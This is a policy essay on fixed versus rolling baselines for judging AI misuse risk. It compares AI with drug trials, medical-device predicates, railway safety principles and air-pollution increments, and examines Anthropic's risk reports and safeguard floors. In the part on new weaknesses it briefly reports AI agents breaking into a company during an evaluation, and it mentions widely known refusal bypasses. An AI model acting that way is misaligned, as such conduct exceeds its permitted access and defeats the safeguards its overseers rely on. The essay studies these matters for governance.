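In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, Saxe says AI helps defenders fix large numbers of bugs and monitor their networks. He also expects governments to retrain open-weight models as powerful cyberweapons, so he doesn't assume the defenders' advantage is permanent.

A software fix protects only the people who install it. In *Anthropic Mythos*, the entrepreneur Steve Blank (2026) expects that improvements at the best-defended organisations will not reach the many smaller ones, leaving flaws open for years. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended. Publishing a fix can even put such organisations in more danger for a while, because attackers can study it to find the flaw.

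An average figure for D would hide this problem. Suppose a fifth of organisations stop 95% of attacks and the rest stop only 30%. The average is 43%, but attackers who can choose their targets will go after the organisations that stop 30%. We therefore learn little about D from the number of flaws Mythos found. It would be more useful to know how long hospitals and schools take to install repairs, and whether that time is getting shorter.

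Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay gives another reason for doubt. They argue that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They had studied about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. This caution limits how suddenly AI can disrupt the economy, but it could also delay the use of AI to protect a hospital or a power grid. As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their 2026 essay, attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before using it to cause harm.

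### The evidence in biology

In biology, Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor mostly describe defences that governments could build. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that information is not enough for a biological attack, which also requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can make these other requirements harder to meet whether or not the attacker uses AI. For example, they can require suppliers of synthetic DNA to check orders for parts of dangerous pathogens. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest tracking access to dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in the system.

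Toner's suggestions include better disease monitoring, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and stockpiles of protective equipment. She calls them a sketch by a non-expert. All of these could raise D, but a developer cannot count them until governments and companies have put them in place.

Defences can weaken too. Toner gives the DNA-screening rules in President Biden's executive order on AI as an example of what governments should do more of. President Trump had revoked that order in January 2025. Suppliers can still screen DNA orders, but a defence that depends on government policy may end when the government changes.

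Some strong defences also predate the baseline year. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. A 2021 baseline already includes that achievement, so only improvements since then count as adaptation.

AI may help defenders more slowly in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can fix a flaw and distribute the fix the same day, but a new vaccine needs trials, factories, and people willing to take it. The attackers' work is also difficult, and few novices in the mid-2025 laboratory trial finished the core tasks. But the Lawfare article predicts that models trained for biological research will probably become able to help design weapons, just as models trained for software engineering became good at cyberattacks.

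The companies' thresholds are consistent with this difference between the two domains. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used a fixed baseline year for biological weapons, but OpenAI names no year in its High threshold for cybersecurity. Neither company gives adaptation as the reason, but a comparison with a fixed year's technology makes more sense for biology if defences there have changed less than in cybersecurity.

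### Proof, cost and delay

Adaptation seldom happens without deliberate effort. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out, and measures whether it worked. They note that society took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. Narayanan and Kapoor want the US government to invest in resilience, but call its record so far "underwhelming". One of the few recent efforts they could cite was a letter from members of Congress urging better coordination on cyber risks.

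The evidence for D also has to be better when A is high, because small errors then matter more. Suppose A is 160 and a developer believes that defences stop 95% of attacks, so 8 succeed. If the true figure is 90%, 16 succeed, so an error of five percentage points doubles the harm. When A was 10 and D was 20%, the same error would have changed the number of successful attacks by only 0.5.

Adaptation costs money even when it works. Suppose each successful attack does $10 million in damage, and defences cost $20 million a year in 2023 and $120 million today. If 8 attacks succeed in both years, the total cost has risen from $100 million to $200 million. A developer that counted only the attacks would conclude that AI had done no additional harm.

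Narayanan and Kapoor consider it an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but hospitals, schools and taxpayers pay instead. Both writers expect resilience to cost far less than strictly controlling access to AI. Much of the spending would also protect people from attackers who don't use AI, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole increase in spending to AI.

Harm also accumulates before defences catch up. Suppose A jumps from 10 to 40, while D rises from 20% to 80% over three years.

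| | D | Successful attacks | Above the 2023 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 20% | 32 | 24 |
| One year later | 40% | 24 | 16 |
| Two years later | 60% | 16 | 8 |
| Three years later | 80% | 8 | 0 |

A comparison made three years after the release would show no increase over 2023, although 48 additional attacks had succeeded by then. If another model had meanwhile doubled A to 80, defences would have to stop 90% of attacks to bring the number of successful ones back to 8. Blank similarly argues that if AI tools for cyberattackers keep improving exponentially, a one-time improvement in defences will fail, and defenders will have to increase their investment as fast as the attacks grow. He hopes that AI tools for defenders will eventually restore a balance.

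Some damage may be permanent, even if society adapts later. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a major disruption to the labour market, which could lead to social instability harder to deal with than the early stages of automation.

### New weaknesses from relying on AI

Adaptation to misuse does not necessarily protect people from AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. Toner says her argument does not cover this danger, because humanity has little experience with it. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor were more confident that defences against misuse would also help against it. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* described how new evidence had changed Narayanan and Kapoor's views on AI safety.

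Defenders who use AI also come to depend on it. Bernardi and colleagues warn that this dependence can compound, because people may need AI auditors to check AI work that they can no longer supervise alone. Suppose a security team stopped 20% of attacks without AI in 2023. It now stops 80% with AI, but would stop only 10% without it because its members have lost some of their skills. If the AI system fails and A is 40, 36 attacks succeed, compared with 32 if the team had kept its old skills. If many organisations rely on the same model, an attacker who disables it can lower D for all of them at once.

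## Moving comparisons in medicine, transport and environmental law

Regulators of medicines, railways and air pollution have worked with fixed and moving comparisons for decades. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly gave the general problem with moving comparisons its best-known name, "shifting baseline syndrome", in 1995. He observed that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal and measured losses from there. If stocks fall by 20% in each generation, each generation sees only its own 20% loss, but after four generations 59% of the fish are gone. Unlike these scientists, who lost the older baseline unintentionally, a company that adopts a rolling baseline gives it up deliberately and may still have the old test results.

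### Drugs that may be slightly worse

When an effective treatment for a deadly disease exists, doctors usually consider it unethical to give trial patients a placebo, so companies test a new drug against the current one. In a *non-inferiority trial*, the new drug passes if the company shows that it is worse by no more than a set margin. Regulators may accept a slightly less effective drug because it is easier to take or has fewer side effects. But if each accepted drug becomes the comparison for the next, these small losses can add up, a problem known as *biocreep*.

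Suppose 40 of every 100 untreated patients die, drug A reduces this to 20, and each new drug is allowed up to 5 more deaths per 100 patients than the drug before it.

| Drug | Deaths per 100 patients | More deaths than with the previous drug | Within the margin of 5? | Keeps at least half of A's benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | – | – | Yes |
| B | 24 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 28 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
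| D | 32 | 4 | Yes | No |
| E | 36 | 4 | Yes | No |
| F | 40 | 4 | Yes | No |

Drug F is no better than no treatment, even though every drug was within the margin. The last column uses a fixed baseline, which rules out drug D. Requiring each drug to keep half the benefit of its immediate predecessor would not work as well, because if A prevents 20 deaths, B could prevent 10, C could prevent 5, and so on towards zero.

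The arithmetic is the same as for risk creep in AI, but a real trial makes the chain much harder to complete. The company has to show with statistical confidence that the loss is below 5, and drug B's true loss of 4 is very close to that limit. With 1,000 patients in each group, drug B would pass only about 8% of the time. An 80% chance would require about 27,000 in each group. Random error therefore usually makes a slightly worse drug fail, whereas it helps a slightly more dangerous AI model pass if the developer treats any statistically insignificant increase in risk as no increase.

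### When biocreep happens in simulations

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated series of 11 trials to find out how often biocreep would occur. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo, and patients on the placebo had a bad outcome at 1.5 times the rate of those on the drug. Each of the next ten trials compared a new drug with an approved one, usually the one that had looked best so far. The new drug passed if it kept at least half of the older drug's benefit, measured on a logarithmic scale.

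They ran 1,000 series for each combination of assumptions and counted how many led to the approval of an ineffective drug (the placebo rate was at most 1.1 times the drug's) or a harmful one. The table gives the worst result under each condition.

| Condition | Series that approved an ineffective drug | Series that approved a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Each drug works equally well in every trial | 6.0% | 1.0% |
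| The share of patients who respond varies at random | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| The share who respond falls steadily | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| The share falls, and analysts ignore uncertainty about the older drug | 48% | 36% |

Biocreep was rare under the first condition and hardly occurred at all under most assumptions about the new drugs. One reason is that the simulated rule was only partly a rolling comparison. To estimate how a new drug compared with a placebo, the analysts added its measured difference from the older drug to the older drug's estimated benefit over a placebo. Every estimate therefore depended on the original placebo trial. A new drug also had to look better than the current standard to replace it, so the standard rose as well as fell.

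The other conditions break the constancy assumption, which is that a drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old one. Everson-Stewart and Emerson lowered the share of patients who could respond from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last, as might happen if patients who do well on existing drugs stop volunteering. Larger trials then gave much less protection. A rolling comparison of AI models depends on a similar assumption if the developer reuses an old estimate of an existing model's risk. That risk may have changed because users have learned to get more out of the model or defences have improved.

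The simulation closest to AI development varied the source of new drugs. In one setting with a steadily falling response, no series approved an ineffective drug when new drugs came from a pool whose average benefit stayed the same. That rose to 23% of series when each new drug was a slightly weaker version of the current standard, even though the analysts handled the uncertainty correctly. AI developers also build on their latest models, so changes between releases are more likely to go in one direction.

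An error in the first trial could also affect drugs approved much later. Among the series that Everson-Stewart and Emerson examined most closely, the first drug's measured benefit was on average about 19% larger, on the logarithmic scale, in those where an ineffective drug was later approved. The first such approval typically came around the ninth trial.

They also tested whether a company could get a useless drug approved more easily by choosing the most favorable comparison. This made almost no difference, because the advantages of a weak comparison drug tended to cancel out. If the comparison drug has a small estimated benefit, for example, the new drug can be only slightly worse. Nothing similar offsets the advantage a developer gains by comparing its AI model with a carelessly protected rival.

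### Evidence from real trials

Patients who don't keep to their assigned treatment can weaken a non-inferiority trial's protection against inferior drugs. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* explains that if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Switching makes the groups more alike, as secret AI use by a control group does in an uplift trial.

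In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) examined the margins of 174 real trials. They assumed that 69% of the drugs entering such trials were at least slightly worse than the current treatment, and simulated which would pass. Of the drugs that passed, 52% were worse. The simulated trials filtered out some inferior drugs, but not enough to keep the average from falling. This result depends heavily on the assumed 69%. When half the drugs entering were assumed to be worse, the share of worse drugs among those that passed fell to 36%.

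A common proposal is to keep using the original baseline. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on trials that tested the comparison drug against placebo.

Drugs and AI models differ in who chooses among them. If a better and a worse drug are both on the market, a well-informed doctor prescribes the better one, so the worse one harms only the patients who receive it. An attacker looks for the AI model that helps most and refuses least. Drug researchers can therefore compare a new drug with the best existing one, but a rolling baseline for misuse has to use the most dangerous existing model, which is also the easiest standard for a new model to meet.

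### Medical devices and their ancestors

In the United States, the manufacturer of a moderate-risk medical device can usually sell it after showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, called the *predicate*. This route is known as 510(k), after a section of federal law. When Congress created the system in 1976, the predicates were devices already on sale by then. In 1990 Congress also allowed comparisons with newer devices, including those that had come through 510(k), so the baseline was no longer fixed and could roll.

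The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which runs the clearance system, requested a review from the Institute of Medicine. The resulting report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), found that officials had sorted the 1976 devices into risk classes by type but had not evaluated the safety or effectiveness of individual devices. Many later devices had therefore been cleared through chains of comparison that began with devices nobody had evaluated. The report concluded that clearance was not a finding that a device was safe or effective, and recommended replacing the process once the FDA had enough information to design a better one.

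The reviewers did not believe that unsafe devices had caused a public-health crisis, and they thought decades of use gave some confidence in the older devices. But they found the data collected after devices went on sale too poor to show how safe the devices were.

Small changes can also accumulate, which critics call "predicate creep". *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) traced the ancestry of a surgical robot, the da Vinci Si. It found 50 devices under 15 of the FDA's product codes, including freezing instruments, ultrasonic cutters and a positioning system classed with operating tables. This shows how far a technology can move through successive comparisons, but not that the robot is unsafe.

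Lefkovich and Rothenberg also describe an artificial hip, the DePuy ASR XL, that combined three features regulators had accepted in separate devices. It went on sale without clinical testing, and the manufacturer later had to recall it because it shed particles. A developer that tests AI models one at a time can make a similar mistake, because two models may be more dangerous together than either is alone.

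Outsiders often cannot check the chain of comparisons. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identified 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants, and found no clinical data on any of them in the FDA's public records.

### What recalls show

A manufacturer may use a recalled device as a predicate. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined devices with a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 with identifiable predicates, 56 had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall. New devices based on such predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as matched devices based on other predicates.

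*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) covers 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. Manufacturers or the FDA eventually recalled 11.4% of them. For the fewer than 1% of devices whose predicates had three or more recalls in progress, the probability of recall was 9.3 percentage points higher than for devices whose predicates had none.

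Both studies found associations, so part of the difference could come from types of device that are hard to make safely. They also show more clearly that devices inherit flaws than that each generation is slightly worse than the last. Inheritance is a problem for AI too, because a company that underestimates the danger of one model repeats the error if it clears the next for being no worse.

Recall figures can make 510(k) look worse than it is, because most of the devices that the FDA reviews go through it. About a third of all devices enter the market through 510(k) and only 1% through premarket approval, the stricter route. According to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, 71% of the most serious recalls between 2005 and 2009 were of 510(k) devices. But *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* found that devices with premarket approval had a recall rate 2.7 times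 as high as 510(k) devices. Premarket approval is for the most dangerous types of device, so its higher recall rate does not mean that stricter review makes devices less safe.

### The FDA's changes to the comparison

In 2018 the FDA proposed encouraging manufacturers to use predicates no more than ten years old, so that new devices would have to match more modern ones. This would have made the baseline roll faster, but newer predicates do not necessarily make devices safer. Everhart and colleagues later found that devices with older predicates had slightly fewer recalls, perhaps because mature technology has fewer unexpected problems.

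The following year, the FDA began letting manufacturers of some well-understood devices meet published performance criteria instead of testing directly against a predicate. The criteria stay the same until the FDA revises them, so they work much like a fixed baseline. The FDA published such criteria for dental implants in late 2024.

The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) tries to improve the choice of predicate. Lockwood, in *FDA new guidance for predicate devices*, lists its four recommendations. Manufacturers should prefer predicates that:

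- the FDA cleared using well-established methods
- meet or exceed expected safety and performance
- have no known safety problems from their use or design
- have had no recall related to their design.

The guidance is not binding, and the FDA still listed it as a draft in March 2026.

A similar rule for AI would stop a company from citing a rival's badly protected model as its baseline. The comparison is limited because a manufacturer can recall a dangerous device, which prevents at least some further harm, but a developer cannot recall an open-weight model. Excluding that model from the baseline would make the assessment stricter but leave the model just as available to attackers.

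### Railways

European railway engineers have used two principles that closely resemble a rolling and a fixed comparison. The first, the French principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"), requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one, so one part may be less safe if others make up for it. Williams and colleagues cite GAMAB as a precedent for marginal risk, but contrast such uses with the way AI companies compare themselves with competitors.

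The German principle of minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts from the death rate of children aged 5 to 15, the lowest of any age group. The European railway standard EN 50126 put this rate at 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year in developed countries. A new transport system must not add significantly to it, which engineers usually take to mean an increase of at most 5%, or 10 deaths a year per million people exposed. The limit does not depend on how safe existing railways are.

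The two principles can give opposite answers. In these invented cases, the figures are deaths a year per million people exposed.

| Existing system | New system | GAMAB | MEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | Fails | Passes |
| 30 | 20 | Passes | Fails |
| 8 | 6 | Passes | Passes |

GAMAB uses a rolling baseline but forbids any worsening, so risk cannot creep up however many new systems engineers approve. Under a rolling marginal-risk test with a threshold of 3, a risk of 2 could rise to 4.5, 7, 9.5 and then 12. GAMAB would rule out the first of these steps, and MEM would rule out the fourth.

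Under GAMAB, the risk per passenger can stay the same while the number of passengers doubles, which also doubles total deaths. Likewise, chatbot accidents double if use doubles and the risk per use stays the same. GAMAB also provides no baseline for a system without an equivalent predecessor. An AI system that might escape human control has no pre-AI counterpart, so a developer could apply GAMAB only by treating an earlier AI system as acceptable.

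EU railway law limits which existing systems engineers may use for comparison. Under a 2013 regulation on risk assessment, a reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. Rail companies also need permission to open a line, so a careless operator cannot lower the standard for everyone else. In AI, a single model released without safeguards could lower the standard that new models must meet to count as "at least as good".

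MEM avoids that problem, but it requires an estimate of the probability of a fatal accident. Railway engineers can base theirs on long records of brakes, signals and collisions, while AI developers have no such records for catastrophes. A limit on each person's risk also suits railways better than threats to everyone at once. On its own, a limit of 10 deaths per million people a year would allow a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that an AI system kills everybody. The railway standard lowers the limit for accidents that could kill many people, but it was designed for train crashes.

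### Air pollution

In 1977 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to keep air that met national standards from deteriorating to the legal limit. It set *increments*, which are limits on how far pollution may rise above a baseline. Increments vary by place and pollutant. For fine particles (PM2.5), the 24-hour average may rise by at most 9 micrograms per cubic metre in most areas and 2 in large national parks and wilderness areas.

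The baseline date varies from place to place. For fine particles, it is the date of the first complete permit application submitted after 20 October 2011 for a major new source of pollution affecting the area. The baseline generally includes pollution from sources that exist on that date. However, emissions from a major plant count toward the allowed increase if construction began after 20 October 2010, so companies cannot avoid the limit by building just before the baseline date. After that date, increases from small businesses and traffic also count.

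Suppose the baseline in an ordinary area is 15 micrograms and pollution may rise by 9, to 24. The first new plant adds 5 and the second adds 3. A third plant that would add 2 cannot get a permit as designed, because the total increase would be 10. Its owner could install better filters or pay another plant to cut its emissions. The national limit of 35 micrograms also applies, so pollution in an area with a baseline of 30 could rise by only 5.

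A rolling test with a threshold of 9 would allow all three plants and any number of similar ones. The increment prevents this by counting every owner's additions together. It also avoids much of the difficulty of recreating an old baseline, because regulators rarely need to know exactly what the air was like on the baseline date. They can use computer models to work out how much later changes in emissions have added to pollution.

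In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempted plants from the full calculation for fine particles if they would add less than 1.2 micrograms over 24 hours in an ordinary area. Nine plants that each added 1.1 at the same place could each have qualified for the exemption, but together they would have exceeded the increment of 9. A federal appeals court struck down the exemption in 2013, after the EPA conceded that its wording left permitting authorities no discretion to require a fuller analysis. The agency later allowed authorities to use similar cut-offs case by case.

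The comparison between air pollution and AI works best for accidents, because each new chatbot user adds to the total harm much as each plant adds smoke. It works less well for misuse, because attackers can choose which model to use, whereas people don't choose the dirtiest plant to breathe from. Several models may also help the same attackers. Any shared risk allowance for AI would need to account for this overlap, and AI developers have no common unit of risk comparable to micrograms per cubic metre for air pollution.

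The increment favours plants that apply early, whereas a rolling baseline can favour the AI developer that waits. The first plant uses the available room, so later ones have to be cleaner or find reductions elsewhere. States can counter this by reserving part of the increment for later applicants, and a plant that closes can also free up room for others.

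## Rules that combine both baselines

Chen and Alaga make three recommendations. A company can follow two of them, stating its baseline and disclosing risk factors, by publishing more. The third, being ready to reduce aggregate risk, is harder because that risk also depends on rivals, so no company controls it alone. Somebody has to decide in advance who will act and when.

The Frontier Model Forum has suggested that developers work towards a shared practice on baselines. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues found that developers still lacked one. A shared practice would make companies' results easier to compare, but if every company adopted the same rolling baseline, risk could still rise gradually. Several possible rules avoid this by using a fixed limit or comparison for some decisions and a moving one for others.

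| Rule | What it compares | Who must act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report both figures | Industry-wide risk, and one company's addition to it | The company's leaders | In use at Anthropic |
| Re-base every year | A new model with the best one on 1 January | The developer that crosses the threshold | Not in use |
| Share an allowance | All developers' additions since a set date | Any developer that would exceed it | Not in use |
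| Set a floor | A company's safeguards with a fixed minimum | Each company | In use at Anthropic, voluntarily |
| Monitor the total | Total risk with a stated limit | A public body | Partial monitoring, no duty to act |

### Anthropic's two measures

Since February 2026, Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), defines marginal risk as the risk that Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. It defines absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's.

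Absolute risk in Anthropic's sense is the total risk if every company were as careful as Anthropic, which can differ from the total risk from the AI systems that actually exist. Suppose six companies would each pose 1 unit of risk if they were as careful as Anthropic. Absolute risk is then 6 units. If one company is careless and poses 10 units while the others pose 1 each, the real total is 15, and neither of Anthropic's figures would show this.

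Anthropic notes that there are many widely known ways to bypass the refusals of most current models, unless the models have filters like its own. An industry in which everyone used such filters would therefore be safer than the real one.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as very low, and the risks from sabotage by AI models and from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It wrote that each of these three ratings held on both measures. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty.

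The agreement between the measures is unsurprising, because if the risk from a whole industry of similar companies is very low, the risk that one of them adds must be very low too. The measures can differ widely only when absolute risk is high. The labels are also coarse. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that Anthropic has a strict definition of "very low", "low" and "medium", so one risk could be several times larger than another with the same label.

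Anthropic published its second report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. The company raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that models act on aims their developers did not intend, from very low to low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. According to Zvi, Anthropic again addressed both absolute and marginal risk, and also revised one of its February ratings for weapons from very low to low. Absolute and marginal risk could have risen together, so these changes do not show whether the two had diverged.

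The tests behind the ratings are also becoming less informative. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer showed gains in capability. When models reach the top score on a test, the results can hide the increase in capability over last month's model and understate the increase since 2023, so publishing both figures would not correct the error.

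Outside reviewers can check unpublished evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on a version of the February report that includes five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version and reviewed the planned changes separately.

### Who approves a marginal-risk argument

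Anthropic's policy adds requirements when the company uses marginal risk to justify going ahead. If Anthropic decides that the industry-wide risk is high, and relies partly on its own small contribution, it must explain:

- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

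If the marginal-risk argument plays "a major role" in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The trust helps choose the board and has no financial stake in the company. In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, can approve the report themselves. The wording in version 3.4 is narrower than Williams and Freund's description of the approval rule, which covers any decision based partly on marginal risk.

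The rule makes it harder for a company to treat a small increase in risk as proof that the total risk is acceptable. Its weakness is that Anthropic itself judges whether the total is "high" and whether an argument played a "major" role. A company that rates the total as low doesn't need a marginal-risk argument, so it avoids the extra scrutiny. Given its February ratings, Anthropic did not have to apply either requirement. The rule also sets no level of total risk at which the board and the trust must refuse.

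Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require the board to approve any model above a set capability level. This would make it harder for the company to avoid a vote by describing its reasons differently. The trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, though Zvi notes that it did not in August.

A stricter rule could attach a response to each combination of results.

| Increase over 2023 | Increase over the best existing model | Response |
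|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Release as usual |
| Large | Large | Hold the model back until strong safeguards are ready |
| Large | Small | Apply strong safeguards and alert a body that can act on every developer |

The model in the laboratory example belongs in the last row because it adds 30 successes to the 2023 figure but only two to last month's. The company still has to protect it, and the alert is needed because one company cannot solve the rest of the problem. The remaining combination, a small increase over 2023 and a large one over the best existing model, cannot occur if the developer measures both on the same scale, because attackers with today's best model can also use the tools of 2023.

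### Moving the baseline once a year

A developer can also move a fixed baseline forward on a schedule, so that the changes from small releases add up until the next move. Anthropic once used a similar rule to decide when to test. From October 2024, it planned a comprehensive assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of post-training improvements had accumulated. Two successive models that each doubled effective compute would together have reached the fourfold threshold.

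Anthropic now combines a fixed reporting schedule with a rolling comparison. It must publish an extra analysis between its regular Risk Reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. A series of slightly better models might never require an extra analysis, but the next regular report would still cover them.

The word "significantly" leaves room for judgment. Zvi reports that Model 2, the unreleased model, was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of diagnosing problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

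Epoch AI's index shows how yearly re-basing might work for the whole industry. If the threshold is set each year at 10 points above the best score on 1 January, a model reaches it in each of the last three years. In the earlier replay, the fixed threshold was crossed for good in September 2024 and the rolling one never was.

In September 2024, o1-mini crossed the threshold by less than half a point. The required score for 2025 was 152.67, ten points above o1's 142.67 at the end of 2024, and the record passed that level in November. GPT-6 Astra narrowly crossed the threshold in September 2026. Epoch's revisions to its scores are as large as the margins in 2024 and 2026, so another edition of the index could reverse either result. A reversal in 2024 would have delayed the crossing only until December, when o1 cleared the threshold by about six points.

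At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, the yearly test therefore triggers repeated warnings. If progress slowed to 9 points a year, no model would ever cross the threshold, even though the record would rise by 45 points in five years. Like the thresholds for AI research, a yearly test mainly measures how fast models improve.

A yearly baseline is also a poor way to decide which safeguards a model needs. On 31 December 2024, a model equal to o1 would have been far above the threshold. The next day it would have been level with the new baseline, though just as dangerous. A developer could avoid this by using the yearly test to decide when to do a new full assessment, and a fixed threshold to decide which safeguards must stay in place.

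The release date also matters, because a model released in December raises the next year's baseline. If OpenAI had held o1 back until January 2025, that year's baseline would have been about six points lower, and GPT-5 would have crossed the threshold by August. A company planning a large advance for the spring could therefore lower its chance of crossing the threshold by releasing an intermediate model just before New Year. Using the average record over the previous year as the baseline would reduce that benefit.

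Finally, the developer that crosses the threshold may have done little to cause the rise. GPT-6 Astra was only about 3.5 points above Claude Fable 5. Most of that year's 10-point rise came from earlier models, whose developers would have had no obligations under this rule.

### Sharing one allowance

Governments could instead set a single limit on how much risk all developers combined may add after a fixed date. Each release would use up part of this allowance, much as each new plant uses up part of the permitted increase in air pollution. With separate rolling limits of 2 units, six developers that each release two models a year can add almost 24 units annually. With a shared allowance of 10 units, they would have to stop there until someone reduced the risk from an existing model.

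The regulator first has to decide how much risk to count against each model. Suppose models A and B would each help the same 28 amateurs succeed. If the regulator goes in order of release, it counts all 28 against A and none against B, so B's developer benefits from releasing later. The regulator could instead average over both possible orders and count 14 against each model. Economists call this average the Shapley value.

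The same method solves a problem in the earlier example of three developers racing to build a dangerous system. The total risk was 89.28%, but each developer added only 2.88 points when measured against the other two, and most of the total belonged to nobody. Averaged over every order, each developer's share is

(72 + 14.4 + 2.88) ÷ 3 = 29.76 points

The three shares now add up to the full 89.28. But the calculation requires estimating the risk from every combination of developers or models. Ten models form 1,023 combinations, so a regulator would have to rely on rough estimates for most of them. The regulator would also need access to closed models, because companies have a reason to understate their share.

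Dividing the allowance is just as contentious. If developers could claim it in order of release, they would race to use it first. If six developers split 10 units equally, none could release a model that added 2 units of risk, even if the other five released nothing. Letting them trade shares would fix this and reward safeguards, since a developer that held 3 units and cut its model's added risk from 3 to 1 could sell the other 2. However, the richest companies could buy most of the allowance. Governments would probably have to run the scheme, because rivals could break competition law by agreeing among themselves who may release what.

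The hardest case is a developer outside the scheme. If it releases an open-weight model that adds 6 units, it permanently uses up that much of the allowance and leaves 4 units for everyone else. The regulator can make the other developers share the 4, which punishes them for an outsider's decision, or raise the limit to 16. If it raises the limit after every such release, the allowance becomes a rolling baseline.

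### A floor that rivals cannot lower

A floor is a minimum level of safeguards that a company maintains whatever its competitors do. Above the floor, it can still respond to its rivals. In the earlier two-company example, full safeguards cost 4, and under a rolling baseline the second company to release could avoid the whole cost. If a floor costing 3 applied to both, the second company would save only 1. A company would then gain by waiting only if going first were worth less than 1, instead of less than 4. The second model would also still have most of its protection.

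Anthropic has set such a floor for chemical and biological weapons by committing to maintain or improve the protections it introduced in May 2025, known as ASL-3. These include filters at least as robust as its first ones, controls on who can use its models without them, payments to people who find ways around the filters, and measures against theft of the models' weights.

Anthropic also uses a fixed comparison to decide which models need these protections. Since launching Claude Opus 4, it has required ASL-3 protections for every model with similar or greater general capabilities. Opus 4's result in the planning trial described earlier was about 2.5 times the control group's score, below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as an indicator. Anthropic applied the protections to Opus 4 anyway as a precaution, and its requirement for later models extends that precaution.

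Using Opus 4 as the reference avoids much of the difficulty of recreating the world of 2023. Anthropic can run the old model and the new one on the same automated tests, without recruiting people who have never used AI. It reserves its more expensive human trials for models below the frontier, whose need for protections is less clear. A rival's release doesn't affect the comparison. It remains unclear whether Opus 4 was the right reference, and Anthropic says it is still significantly uncertain how much risk that model and its successors pose.

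A company can fail to maintain its floor without deciding to lower it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month gap in these protections, from May 2025 to April 2026. The company's written commitment did not prevent the gap, though Anthropic eventually disclosed it itself in the August Risk Report.

A fixed set of safeguards can also become inadequate as attacks increase. Suppose filters stop 95% of attacks that would otherwise succeed. If there are 40 such attacks a year, two succeed. If better models raise the number to 160, eight succeed with the same filters. To keep successful attacks at two a year, the filters would have to stop 98.75%. Anthropic's floor commits it to certain measures. The company expects to keep the risk from individuals and small groups low but does not guarantee this, because attackers adapt.

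Williams and Freund call Anthropic's unconditional commitments relatively modest and suggest adding minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals. They also find it unclear whether the company would pause if it could not meet the commitments it has retained. These commitments don't depend on what competitors do, but Anthropic's board can still weaken them by changing the policy after consulting the trust, and only a law could prevent that.

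### Monitoring the total

None of these rules guarantees that anyone will act when the combined risk from all models becomes too high. Even Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry leave this gap. Anthropic thinks each developer should make a strong argument that people will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its models. Suppose "significantly" means at least one extra successful attack a year. Twenty developers that each added 0.9 attacks a year would all meet the standard, but together they would add 18.

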